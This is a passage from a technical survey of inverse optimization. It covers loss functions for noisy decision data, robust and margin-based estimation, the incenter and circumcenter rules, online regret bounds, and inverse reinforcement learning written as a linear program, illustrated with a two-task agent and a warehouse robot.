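For problems with more parameters, Aswani and colleagues propose first averaging the decisions recorded in similar situations, which removes much of the noise, and then minimizing the suboptimality of the averages. The minimization is a convex problem, and they prove that the method is consistent for strictly convex costs under further conditions. In a simulation with 100 unknown weights and 1,000 observations, its error was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the first-order loss and 17.8 for the KKT loss. Li and colleagues point out that the averaging works poorly when describing a situation takes many numbers, because few situations are then similar.

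Noise-free data are much easier to learn from. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that always optimizes one of the candidate objectives. Its bound on the error in predicting new decisions shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is the number of unknown parameters and T the number of observations. The paper proves that this rate is the best possible for the estimators it studies. For a harder problem, with some whole-number decisions and partly unknown constraints, *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a bound by Kitaoka on the expected suboptimality loss that shrinks only with the square root of d/N, where N is the number of observations. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as much data, compared with ten times as much for the first bound.

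### When noise cannot average to zero

Ahmadi and colleagues show that, for an agent with a linear objective and a unique best decision, the assumption that noise averages to zero fails whenever there is any noise and every recorded decision is feasible. Every other feasible decision has a lower objective value than the best one, so the average of the recorded decisions does too, and it cannot be the best decision. In the 100 records from situation A, the average decision is (2.9, 1), and it stays there with more data of the same kind instead of approaching the corner.

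For a linear objective, the average suboptimality loss in a situation depends only on the average decision. This helps if the noise averages to zero, because the errors cancel. (For them to cancel, the observer must count an infeasible record that scores better than the optimum as a negative loss. Squaring the losses, as in the counterexample above, prevents this.) But if the average decision lies inside the allowed region, the observer is in effect explaining an agent that always chooses an interior point.

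### The pull towards indifference

We can now fit p to the 100 records. For p ≥ 0.5, the best choice earns 2p + 1 and (2, 1) earns p + 1, so each of the ten records of (2, 1) has a suboptimality loss of p. The other 90 have no loss, so the average is 0.1p. Below 0.5, the average is 2 − 3.9p, which is greater than 0.05. The smallest average loss is therefore 0.05, at p = 0.5.

This estimate is strange because an agent with p = 0.5 is indifferent between all the ways of dividing its 4 units from (1, 3) to (3, 1), but the real agent chose (3, 1) 90 times out of 100 and never gave the second task more than one unit. It may value the first task far more than the second. The estimate would be the same if its true p were 0.9.

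The distance loss also gives p = 0.5, but for a different reason. When p is above 0.5, the optimal decision nearest to (2, 1) is (3, 1), at a squared distance of 1, so the average over all the records is 0.1. At p = 0.5, the whole edge from (1, 3) to (3, 1) is optimal. The nearest point on it to (2, 1) is (2.5, 1.5), at a squared distance of 0.5, so the average is 0.05. An objective that makes the agent indifferent has a lower loss because many decisions are optimal under it, and the observer compares each record with the closest one.

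The same thing happens in the simplest case, with one interior decision. Elhedhli and Okur describe Chan, Lee and Terekhov's closed-form solution to this case. The observer finds the side of the allowed region closest to the decision and takes the objective perpendicular to that side. This objective always makes the agent indifferent between all points on that side. For the single decision (2, 1), the closest side is x1 + x2 = 4, which again gives p = 0.5.

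One remedy is to allow the model to predict only vertices, as Gupta and Zhang proposed. This is reasonable for linear objectives, because the best decision is then almost always a single vertex. At p = 0.5 the optimal vertices are (1, 3) and (3, 1). The nearer one to (2, 1) is (3, 1), at a squared distance of 1, so the advantage of indifference disappears. The average loss is now 0.1 for every p from 0.5 to 1:

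| p | Average suboptimality loss | Average distance loss | Average distance loss, vertices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tie reflects the evidence better, because it leaves the same range that the observer would have inferred from the choice (3, 1) alone, and the ten other records give no good reason to narrow it.

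The suboptimality loss's pull toward lower p depends on how the weights are normalized and which mistakes the agent makes. When the weights add up to one, lowering p reduces the loss from missing a unit of the first task. If the observer instead fixes the weight on the first task at one and infers the weight on the second, each (2, 1) has a loss of 1 for every p from 0.5 to 1, and the pull disappears. It also disappears with weights that add up to one if five of the ten mistakes are (2, 1) and five are (3, 0). Their losses are p and 1 − p, so the average loss over all choices is 0.05 throughout the range. Minimizing the suboptimality loss therefore tends to give too little weight to whatever the agent most often fails to get.

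More varied situations help with both losses. Suppose the shared limit is r·x1 + x2 ≤ 2 + 2r, where r is the number of units of the second task that can be exchanged for one unit of the first. In situation A, r is 1, and in situation B it is 2. Let r vary evenly between 1 and 2, and let the true p be 0.6. The agent then prioritizes the first task when r is below 1.5 and the second when r is above it. In a tenth of the cases, it spends one unit less on the first task than it should.

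With unlimited data of this kind, minimizing the suboptimality loss gives p ≈ 0.596 and minimizing the distance loss gives exactly 0.6. An agent with p = 0.5 would be indifferent only at r = 1, so indifference no longer gives that estimate an advantage. It also predicts the wrong corner whenever r is between 1 and 1.5. The mistakes still do not average to zero, so Aswani and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, but the distance loss succeeds because the corners are far apart compared with the size of the mistakes.

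Margin-based losses, which require the observed decision to score better than its alternatives by some amount, are another way to discourage indifference. Li and colleagues smooth the forward problem instead. They assume the agent maximizes its reward minus a small multiple λ of a curved function such as x1² + x2², and use the suboptimality loss for this modified problem. The modified problem always has a unique solution, which changes gradually with θ. For linear rewards, the new loss is convex and has a simple formula for its slope, and they prove that a small excess loss implies a small error in the predicted decisions. In their simulations and tests on real data, the method was more accurate and much faster than earlier ones.

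Smoothing alone does not solve the problem in situation A. The smoothed agent's best choice there moves along the edge from (2, 2) at p = 0.5 to (3, 1) at p = 0.5 + 2λ. Fitting the 100 records gives p = 0.5 + 1.9λ. This estimate depends on how much smoothing the observer chose, and it approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 0.

### Allowing for bounded rationality

An observer who knows that the agent accepts any decision within δ of the best has no reason to penalize such decisions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define the *bounded-rationality loss* as the amount by which the suboptimality exceeds δ, or zero if it does not. For an observer who does not know δ but can rule out the other sources of misfit, they propose finding the smallest δ that explains every decision, together with the θ that achieves it. This problem is convex if the candidate objectives are linear in θ.

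A known tolerance removes the pull towards a single value but leaves a wide range of possible values. Suppose the agent's true p is 0.8, so that each choice of (2, 1) falls 0.8 short of the best option, and the observer knows that the tolerance δ is 0.8. Then every p from 0.4 to 0.8 has a loss of zero. Values below 0.5 also have a loss of zero because the loss ignores how often the agent makes each choice, so even the 90 choices of (3, 1) can count as tolerable mistakes. If the observer has to estimate δ as well, the pull towards indifference returns, and the estimate is p = 0.5 with δ = 0.5.

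An agent may also be boundedly rational while the records of its decisions are noisy. For this case, Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, develops an estimator that infers both the parameters of the agent's problem and how suboptimal its decisions are. A model that allows for suboptimal decisions predicts a set of acceptable decisions in each situation instead of one, and standard statistical theory does not apply directly to sets. Aswani extends the theory and proves that the estimator is consistent under mild conditions, unlike earlier approaches, which are inconsistent when the data are noisy. The estimated suboptimality also indicates how predictable the agent is.

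When the agent's decisions are suboptimal, the suboptimality loss is positive even at the true weights. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* therefore proposes finding an objective whose optimal decisions outperform the agent's, instead of one under which the agent's decisions are optimal. The method suits an observer who wants to do the agent's job better, but not one who wants to predict what the agent will do.

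### Outliers and quantiles

An average loss depends on every record, including those that are wrong. An observer who expects a few bad records can instead minimize a quantile of the losses. Minimizing the 90th percentile, for example, makes the largest loss among the best-fitting 90% of records as small as possible and ignores the rest. In situation A, the 90th percentile is zero for every p from 0.5 to 1, so the ten records of (2, 1) no longer have any influence.

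The result depends on where the observer sets the cut-off. With eleven records of (2, 1) instead of ten, the 90th percentile of the suboptimality loss would be p, and the estimate would go back to 0.5. Quantiles are also harder to minimize than averages because the resulting problems are generally not convex. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues warn that a quantile may enlarge the set of objectives that fit, since an objective only has to explain part of the data. A quantile method may also discard genuine decisions. If an agent behaves differently in a few cases because it wants something that is rarely available, the method may discard the only evidence of what it wants.

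The *conditional value-at-risk* instead averages the losses in the worst-fitting part of the data. It leads to convex problems more readily, but it gives outliers more influence. If the observer averages the worst 10% of the suboptimality losses in situation A, only the ten records of (2, 1) count, and the estimate is again 0.5.

### Robust estimation

A small sample may also be unrepresentative, so an objective that fits it closely may predict new decisions badly. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues guard against this by choosing the objective with the smallest worst-case loss across many distributions that could plausibly have produced the data.

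They define "plausible" with the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture two probability distributions as two piles of sand, it is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a grain costs its mass times the distance. (This is the simplest version. Others use powers of the distance.) The observer takes all distributions within a distance ε of the observed data, which form a *Wasserstein ball*, and solves

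minimize, over θ, the largest average loss under any distribution in the ball.

With ε = 0 and feasible records, this is ordinary loss minimization. A larger ε acts as a regularizer.

If noise moves the distribution of the records by at most ε0, and extreme records are sufficiently rare, then a ball of radius ε0 + ε_N contains the true, noise-free distribution with probability at least 1 − β. The term ε_N depends on β and shrinks as the number of observations N grows. When the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss the observer computed is an upper bound on the average loss for new decisions. If the candidate costs are all sufficiently curved, the inequality between the losses also gives a bound on the distance loss.

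The guarantee covers predictions of decisions but does not ensure that θ is close to the truth. It can also require a very large ball. For the simplest version of the distance, if ten numbers describe the situation and ten describe the decision, ε_N shrinks in inverse proportion to the twentieth root of N, so halving it takes about a million times as much data. In their experiments, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead chose ε by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data with several values of ε and keeping the one that best predicted the rest.

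For linear objectives that do not depend on the situation, the robust problem with the suboptimality loss is no harder than a standard convex problem. For quadratic objectives, even computing the worst-case loss of one candidate is NP-hard, so the method solves an approximation that never underestimates this loss.

They tested the method on simulated shoppers who buy ten products. The shoppers had a quadratic utility, except in one case where their utility was built from square roots and no candidate could match it. The table gives the average squared distance between predicted and optimal purchases.

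| Source of misfit | First-order loss | Suboptimality loss | Robust suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, all records feasible | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Noise, some records infeasible | 0.63 | unbounded | 0.24 |
| Wrong model class | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Robustness helped most when some records were infeasible. In the first row, most of the improvement came from replacing the first-order loss with the suboptimality loss, and robustness added less.

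In tests with linear objectives and only ten observations, the robust method always had a lower suboptimality loss on new decisions than the first-order method. The loss fell from 0.14 to 0.12 in the smallest problems and from 0.62 to 0.54 in the largest. The distance loss improved less, and not at all in the largest problems. The robust method also predicted decisions better than minimizing the distance loss directly, even though the distance loss measures prediction error. With more than ten observations, the solver for the distance loss found no solution, even when decisions had only ten components. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that robustness may help more than using the correct loss. This is compatible with Aswani and colleagues' results, which apply when data accumulate and the observer can minimize the distance loss.

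However, robustness does not correct the pull towards indifference. If the observer uses Euclidean distance and keeps the situation fixed, a small ball of radius ε adds ε·√(p² + (1−p)²) to the average suboptimality loss, which is 0.1p in situation A. Both terms grow as p rises above 0.5, so the robust estimate is still 0.5.

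## Rules for choosing one objective among many

The two-task agent chose (3, 1) in situation A and (1.5, 3) in situation B, so p lies between 0.5 and 2/3. The suboptimality and distance losses are both zero throughout this interval, so minimizing them cannot narrow the range further.

Now suppose the agent faces situation C, where 3·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 6, with x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 3 as before, so that one unit of the first task trades for 1.5 units of the second. If p is above 0.6, the agent picks (2, 0), which earns 2p. If p is below 0.6, it picks (0, 3), which earns 3·(1−p). Objectives that fit the data equally well therefore predict different choices, and an observer who needs a prediction has to select one by some other rule.

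### The objective nearest to a guess

Under the most common rule, as Chan and colleagues describe it, the observer starts with a guess, called the nominal objective, and chooses the point in the inverse-feasible set nearest to it. If the guess is already in the set, the observer keeps it. In the example, a nominal p of 0.9 gives 2/3 and a nominal p of 0.3 gives 0.5.

With more than two weights, the answer also depends on how the observer measures distance. Suppose an agent has three tasks, and one of its choices shows that a unit of the first is worth no more than two units of the second plus one of the third. The observer's guess was (4, 1, 1), which values the first task at 4 and the alternative at only 3. The three usual measures correct the guess differently:

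| Distance | What it measures | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Sum of the changes | (4, 1.5, 1) |
| 2-norm | Straight-line distance | (3.83, 1.33, 1.17) |
| ∞-norm | Largest single change | (3.75, 1.25, 1.25) |

The 1-norm makes the whole correction in the weight where a change has the most effect, and the ∞-norm changes every weight by the same amount. Using the 1-norm, the observer would conclude that the second task is worth 1.5 times as much as the third. Using the ∞-norm, the observer would conclude that the two are worth the same. The agent's choice provides no evidence for either conclusion.

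If the observer's guess does not fit the behaviour, the rule selects an objective on the boundary of the set of those that do, whichever distance the observer uses. There, the agent is indifferent between one of its observed choices and some alternative. At p = 0.5 it is indifferent in situation A, and at p = 2/3 in situation B. The rule therefore tends to select objectives under which the agent only just preferred what it did.

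The guess alone can also determine a prediction. The corrected p always falls on the same side of 0.6 as the nominal p, so the observer would have made the same prediction for situation C without seeing the agent do anything. This is acceptable if the guess rests on good evidence from elsewhere, such as travel times that traffic planners have measured, but the agent's behaviour does not add to that evidence.

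### The sparsest objective

Another rule is to choose the objective with the fewest non-zero weights among those that fit the agent's behaviour. The observer first tries objectives that depend on one feature, then those that depend on two, and so on until one fits. The rule suits an observer who has listed many features but expects the agent to care about only a few.

Searching all the combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million. The usual substitute is to minimize the 1-norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. This doesn't work when the weights must be non-negative and add up to one, because their 1-norm is then always one. The observer has to fix the scale in some other way, such as with the margins described below.

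After situation A alone, the sparsest objective is p = 1, which gives the second task no value. The agent spent a unit on that task, but under p = 1 it had no better use for the unit. Situation B rules out p = 1. Neither weight can now be zero, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one remaining value of p to another.

Choosing the sparsest objective can mislead when two features always change together. If every faster route in the data is also shorter, an objective that weights only time may fit as well as one that weights both time and distance. The sparsest objective leaves out one of these features, and the observer can't tell whether the agent cared about it until the agent has to choose between a faster route and a shorter one.

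### Margins and the incenter

The observer can also require the agent's choices to be clearly better than the alternatives. The *margin* of a choice is the difference in reward between it and the next-best corner. The widest-margin rule picks the objective whose smallest margin across all situations is as large as possible. The margin over (1, 3) in situation A is 4p − 2, which grows with p, while the margin over (3, 0) in situation B is 3 − 4.5p, which shrinks. The rule therefore picks p = 10/17 (about 0.588), where both margins are about 0.35.

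This answer depends on the scale of the limits in each situation. If every limit in situation B were ten times larger, the agent would choose (15, 30), which carries the same information about p. But the margin in situation B would also be ten times larger, and the widest-margin rule would give p = 0.6, the value at which the agent is indifferent in situation C.

The *incenter* avoids this problem by dividing each margin by the distance between the two decisions. Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani (2025), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, define it as the direction inside the cone of fitting objectives that makes the largest angle with the nearest boundary. It is the axis of the widest round cone that fits inside the set. In the example, the boundaries are the directions (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the incenter lies halfway between them, at p ≈ 0.58.

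To compute the incenter, the observer finds the shortest vector of weights r such that, for every observed decision x̂ and every alternative x in the same situation,

r·(x̂ − x) ≥ ‖x̂ − x‖.

Each alternative defines one boundary of the cone, and the inequality keeps r at least one unit away from it. A vector that points close to a boundary has to be long to satisfy this, so the shortest vector points down the middle of the cone. The problem is convex, and it is practical to solve whenever the observer can list the alternatives. The cone must have an interior, because otherwise no objective can be at least one unit away from every boundary.

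Scroccaro and colleagues show that the incenter is the objective that tolerates the largest disturbance of the data before some observed decision stops being optimal. They also generalize the problem so that, instead of minimizing the length of r, the observer can minimize its 1-norm or its distance from a nominal objective. The observer can also measure the distance between decisions in other ways. In one version, this distance is the number of yes-or-no components on which two decisions disagree. This version is equivalent to maximum margin planning, a 2006 method for learning from demonstrations, and is closely related to support vector machines, which separate classes of data by the widest possible gap.

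### A margin for noisy data

The incenter does not exist when no objective fits every decision. For such data, Scroccaro and colleagues turn the inequality into a penalty, the *augmented suboptimality loss*. For rewards, it is

the largest value, over x in X, of r·x + d(x̂, x), minus r·x̂,

where d is the distance between the two decisions. With d equal to zero, this is the ordinary suboptimality loss. The extra term gives each alternative a head start proportional to its distance from the observed decision, so an objective that makes the agent indifferent no longer has a low loss.

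The effect is large for the 100 records from situation A, of which 90 are (3, 1) and ten are (2, 1). The ordinary suboptimality loss gave p = 0.5. The augmented loss, with Euclidean distance and a very small penalty on the length of r, gives r = (2.41, 1), or p ≈ 0.71. This is the incenter for the choice (3, 1) alone. The ten (2, 1) records would affect the answer only if they made up more than 40% of the data. The agent's true p could still be 0.55 or 0.95, because r = (2.41, 1) is only the central direction in the range that (3, 1) leaves open.

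Scroccaro and colleagues tested these rules on simulated agents that made yes-or-no decisions, such as which of six products to buy. They compared seven ways to choose among the objectives that fit up to 100 noise-free decisions. The incenter and two variants based on cones with an elliptical cross-section came closest to the true weights and predicted new decisions best. The incenter took 98 seconds in total, while the elliptical variants took 915 and 1,345 seconds. Picking any objective that fit the decisions took 69 seconds but gave worse predictions.

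In a second test with ten yes-or-no decisions, they perturbed the agent's weights before each choice, so probably no single objective fitted all the data. The augmented loss and its elliptical variant did best. The augmented loss took 241 seconds, compared with 230 for the ordinary suboptimality loss and 6,192 for the distance loss.

The true weights in these tests came from a uniform distribution, which suits a rule that picks a central objective. The tests do not show how the incenter compares with a good nominal objective, or with the sparsest objective when the agent really cares about only a few features. (One further test did include a 1-norm penalty, but it compared the speed of algorithms, and the true weights were again uniform.)

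### The circumcenter and worst-case regret

The incenter maximizes the distance to the nearest objective that does not fit the observed decisions, while the *circumcenter* minimizes the distance to the farthest objective that does. The circumcenter is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the whole inverse-feasible set.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) derives the circumcenter from how much an observer could lose by acting on the wrong objective. In a new situation, the observer chooses the decision that is best under an estimated objective. The *regret* is how much worse this decision scores under the agent's true objective than the best available decision. If the true weight vector has length one and no two allowed decisions are more than one unit apart, the worst possible regret is the sine of the angle between the estimated and true weights,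 for angles up to 90 degrees.

In the worst case, the observer chooses between two options that differ in a direction at right angles to the estimated weights. The estimate scores both options equally, so the observer may pick the wrong one. The loss is then the component of the true weights in that direction, which is the sine of the angle between the true and estimated weights.

Since the true objective could be anywhere in the set, the observer limits the worst case by choosing the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any objective in the set. Besbes and colleagues prove that the regret of this choice is at most the sine of that angle, and that for some sets no rule can guarantee less. After situation A alone, the angle is 22.5 degrees and the bound is 0.38. Adding situation B reduces the angle to 9.2 degrees and the bound to 0.16. An observer who instead used p = 2/3, the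 answer obtained from a nominal p of 0.9, could have a regret of up to 0.32.

The incenter and the circumcenter are the same direction when there are two weights, but they can be far apart when there are three. Suppose a slice through a narrow cone of fitting objectives is a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. The incenter is inside the triangle, one unit from each side. The circumcenter is the midpoint of the longest side, 2.5 units from every corner. The incenter has a larger worst-case error because its farthest corner is 3.2 units away. But the circumcenter is on the boundary, so even a tiny change in the data could rule it out.

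Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the objective that fits the data and lies farthest from a given estimate is NP-hard in general. In their noise-free test, the circumcenter took 1,323 seconds to compute and gave worse predictions than the incenter. They suggest that rules do better in practice when they choose a point well inside the set of objectives that fit.

The table shows where each rule puts p. The last column gives the prediction after situations A and B.

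| Rule | p after A | p after A and B | Prediction in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to a nominal 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.667 | (2, 0) |
| Nearest to a nominal 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 3) |
| Sparsest | 1 | anything from 0.5 to 0.667 | either |
| Widest margin | 0.6 | 0.588 | (0, 3) |
| Incenter or circumcenter | 0.707 | 0.581 | (0, 3) |

If the observer has to act for the agent in situation C, (0, 3) is the more cautious choice because it loses at most 0.33, if p is 2/3, while (2, 0) loses 0.5 if p is 0.5. This is a reason for the observer to choose (0, 3), but not evidence that the agent would.

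### Learning one situation at a time

So far, the observer has had all the data at the start. In *online* inverse optimization, the observer encounters situations one at a time, recommends a decision in each, and then sees what the agent chose. For example, a medical system might suggest a treatment for each patient and then learn what an experienced doctor would have done.

Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, update the weights after each round t by

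new weights = old weights + η_t·(agent's choice − observer's recommendation),

and then move to the nearest allowed weights. If the agent did more of something than the observer recommended, its weight rises. If the two agree, nothing changes. The step size η_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so later mistakes cause smaller corrections. A second version multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, which keeps them positive.

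Suppose the two-task agent's true p is 0.65, and the observer starts at p = 0.4 with a step size of 0.07/√t:

1. In situation A, the observer recommends (1, 3) and the agent chooses (3, 1). The recommendation loses 0.6 under the true objective, and p rises to 0.54.
2. In situation B, both choose (1.5, 3), and p stays the same.
3. In situation C, the observer recommends (0, 3) and the agent chooses (2, 0). The loss is 0.25, and p rises to 0.64.

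From then on, the observer recommends the right decision in all three situations. Its total regret stays at 0.85.

Bärmann and colleagues prove that the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof adds two errors together. The first is the regret, and the second is the suboptimality loss of the agent's choice under the observer's current objective. Neither can be negative, because each decision is the best one under its own objective. Their sum is

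(current weights − true weights)·(recommendation − agent's choice),

and standard results in online learning limit how fast the total of such terms can grow. The argument needs only a way to solve the forward problem, so it also covers decisions that must be whole numbers.

For the multiplicative version, the average regret after T rounds is at most 2K·√(ln n / T), where n is the number of weights and K is the largest difference in any one component between two allowed decisions. In the two-task example, K is 3, so the average regret is guaranteed to be below 0.1 after about 2,500 rounds. As the example above suggests, actual progress can be much faster.

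### How small the total regret can be

Under the 1/√T guarantee, total regret can still grow with √T. Much slower growth is possible because every mistake gives information about the true weights. The agent's choice is at least as good as the recommendation under the true objective, and no better than it under the current estimate. Each mistake therefore defines a flat cut through the space of weights, with the true weights on one side and the estimate on the other, though either may lie on the cut itself.

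A cut through the middle of the inverse-feasible set removes a large part of it, but a cut near the edge may remove almost nothing. Besbes and colleagues find that using the circumcenter in every round can therefore fail badly. If the circumcenter lies on the boundary, as in the right-angled triangle above, an adversary can keep offering choices that cause substantial regret but remove very little of the set, so the total regret grows in proportion to T.

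One rule is to enclose the set of candidate weights in a slightly larger cone with an elliptical cross-section and choose its axis, which always lies well inside the cone. A mistake with large regret then always removes a substantial part of the cone. With d weights, the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than d⁴·ln T.

In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) achieve regret of d·ln T with a method whose computing time per round does not grow with T. The method keeps a matrix that records how much information it has gathered in each direction, and takes shorter steps in directions where it has gathered more. Earlier methods with logarithmic regret had to store constraints from every past round.

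In 2026, the regret bounds for practical methods also stopped depending on the number of rounds, T. Sakaue (2026) proved in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that a randomized method can keep the expected total regret below a constant times √d for any number of rounds, provided that the weights and decisions have length at most one. But its computing time had no polynomial bound. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) achieved the same rate with an efficient deterministic method in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Their method also takes shorter steps in familiar directions, but it cancels a past reduction in step size once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the method made that reduction. Colosseum, an automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4 model, first found the proof.

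They bound the total regret by 13·√d, where d is the number of weights. For an agent with 100 weights, a single bad recommendation can lose up to 2, but the observer loses less than 130 in total, however many rounds there are. No method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. Suppose that in each of d rounds the agent can gain or lose one unit of something that has not come up before, and its weight on that thing is equally likely to be 1/√d or −1/√d. The observer can only guess, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d each time it is wrong, which adds up to √d on average.

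Total regret can be bounded even with infinitely many mistakes, as long as the mistakes shrink fast enough. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number of mistakes is also finite when the agent solves a linear problem in bounded whole numbers and always has a unique best decision.

### When the agent makes mistakes

Most of these results assume that the agent always chooses optimally. If it does not, researchers measure regret against what the agent actually did. Sakaue and colleagues prove a bound of order d·ln T + √(D·d·ln T), where D is the total amount by which the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the dependence on T. When the decision sets have bounded size, the new bound for non-negative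 weights that sum to one, as in the two-task example, is of order ln(d+1) + √(D·ln(d+1)).

If the agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, D grows in proportion to T and the bound grows with √T, so the average regret still cannot stay above zero. In the long run, the observer's recommendations are on average at least as good as the agent's decisions.

The weights may still be wrong. Bärmann and colleagues' update moves down the slope of the suboptimality loss, so it also tends towards indifference. If the agent stays in situation A and sometimes chooses (2, 1), each such choice slightly lowers the estimate of p. Eventually the estimate falls below 0.5, the observer recommends (1, 3), and the agent's next choice of (3, 1) raises it again. The estimate ends up hovering around 0.5, whether the true p is 0.6 or 0.9.

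### Low regret without the right objective

Even with a perfect agent, low regret means only that the observer made good recommendations in the situations it met. If situation C had never come up in the three-round example, p would have stayed at 0.54. The observer would have made no more mistakes in A and B, and its total regret would have stopped at 0.6, but it would still have predicted the wrong choice in C.

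In a more extreme case from Bärmann and colleagues, an agent cares only about the second of two components, and the first is fixed at zero in every situation. An observer that puts 99% of the weight on the first component still recommends the best decision every time, because only the second can vary. Its regret is zero from the first round, so it never gets any sign that its weights are wrong.

The proof by Gupta and colleagues shows that the distance between the final estimate and the true weights is at most about 1.46 times the greatest length the true weights could have. This guarantee is weaker than the one the observer had before seeing any data, because the method starts with all weights at zero, which is at most one such length from the true weights. The guarantee for the recommendations, however, is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve.

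To identify the objective itself, an observer needs situations in which the remaining candidates would lead to different choices. Besbes and colleagues contrast their setting with choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method in which the researcher designs the questions and can choose ones that reveal what is still unknown about a consumer's preferences. Situation C is such a question for an observer who has already seen the two-task agent in situations A and B.

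## Inverse reinforcement learning written as a linear program

The two-task agent's choice in one situation had no effect on the situations it met next. In a Markov decision process, each action affects which states the agent faces later, so the observer has to explain a whole policy at once. With the right variables, finding the best policy is still a linear program, and the test based on prices gives every reward function that fits the policy.

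### Occupancy measures

In this example, a warehouse robot is always either at the dock or at the shelf. At each step it can wait or drive to the other place. It starts at the dock, and the discount factor γ is 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic simple. The observer sees the robot drive to the shelf and wait there from then on.

The robot's total reward is linear in its *occupancy measure* d but not in its action probabilities, because a change in what it does at the dock also changes how often it is at the shelf. The entry d(s, a) is the sum, over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of (1−γ)·γ^t times the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The robot spends the first step driving from the dock and all later steps waiting at the shelf, so d(dock, drive) and d(shelf, wait) are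 both 0.5, and the other two entries are zero.

A policy's total discounted reward, multiplied by 1−γ, is the sum of r(s, a)·d(s, a) over all pairs of state and action. This scaled total is linear in d. The agent cannot choose d freely, because it has to reach a state before it can act there. For every state s, d must satisfy a *flow constraint*:

the sum over a of d(s, a) = (1−γ)·ν(s) + γ·(the sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′)).

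Here ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side is the share of discounted time the agent spends in s. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s or by arriving from the previous step.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, restate a standard result that the non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. To recover the policy, divide each d(s, a) by the total for its state. The forward problem is therefore:

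maximize the sum of r(s, a)·d(s, a), subject to the flow constraints and d ≥ 0.

The robot's problem has four variables and two equations, so the allowed region is two-dimensional. It is a triangle whose corners correspond to the observed policy, waiting at the dock forever, and driving back and forth.

Each flow constraint has a dual variable v(s), which measures how much the best total would improve if the agent started in s more often. At the optimum, this is the value of the state. The constraints of the dual problem are

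v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·(the expected v of the next state), for every s and a,

which is the Bellman equation with an inequality in place of the maximum.

### The rewards that fit

In a linear program with inequality constraints, the objectives that fit a decision are the non-negative combinations of the active normals. Equality constraints change this in one way. They are always active, and their multipliers can have either sign, because an equality is the same as two opposite inequalities. The constraint d(s, a) ≥ 0 is active whenever the agent never takes a in s. The inverse-feasible set therefore consists of all rewards of the form

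r(s, a) = v(s) − γ·(the expected v of the next state) − λ(s, a),

where v can be any list of numbers, every λ(s, a) is at least zero, and λ(s, a) is zero for every pair that the agent uses. In the states that the agent visits, v(s) is the value of the state and λ(s, a) is what the agent would lose by taking a once and then returning to its policy.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes this set as the normal cone to the region of occupancy measures at the observed point. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) prove that the set is still a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous, provided that costs and transitions vary smoothly enough.

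For the robot, eliminating v and λ leaves two inequalities:

r(dock, wait) ≤ 0.5·r(dock, drive) + 0.5·r(shelf, wait),

r(shelf, drive) ≤ 1.5·r(shelf, wait) − 0.5·r(dock, drive).

Two inequalities on four unknown numbers leave a very large set of solutions. The formula also shows that every deterministic policy, however pointless it looks, has a nontrivial reward that fits it. Setting v to zero everywhere and λ to one on every unused action gives a reward that only penalizes departures from the policy. An observer who allows a separate reward for each state-action pair can therefore never conclude from a deterministic policy that the agent has no objective.

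At the other extreme, suppose the agent takes each action some of the time in every state. Then all the λ(s, a) are zero, and every policy is optimal under every reward that fits. An observer who assumes the agent is exactly optimal must therefore conclude that it is indifferent between all policies.

### Potential shaping as a fact about equality constraints

Take any linear program that maximizes r·x subject to the equations A·x = b, possibly with further constraints. Multiply each equation by some number y_i, and add the resulting combination of the rows of A to r. The objective at x then changes by

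y·(A·x) = y·b,

which is the same for every allowed x. The new objective ranks all the allowed decisions exactly as the old one did. For example, if the two-task agent had to spend exactly 4 units of effort, adding k to both of its weights would add 4k to the reward of every choice.

In the occupancy-measure program, the equations are the flow constraints, with one row per state. If φ(s) is the multiplier for state s, adding the combination of rows changes the reward to

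r(s, a) + φ(s) − γ·(the expected φ of the next state).

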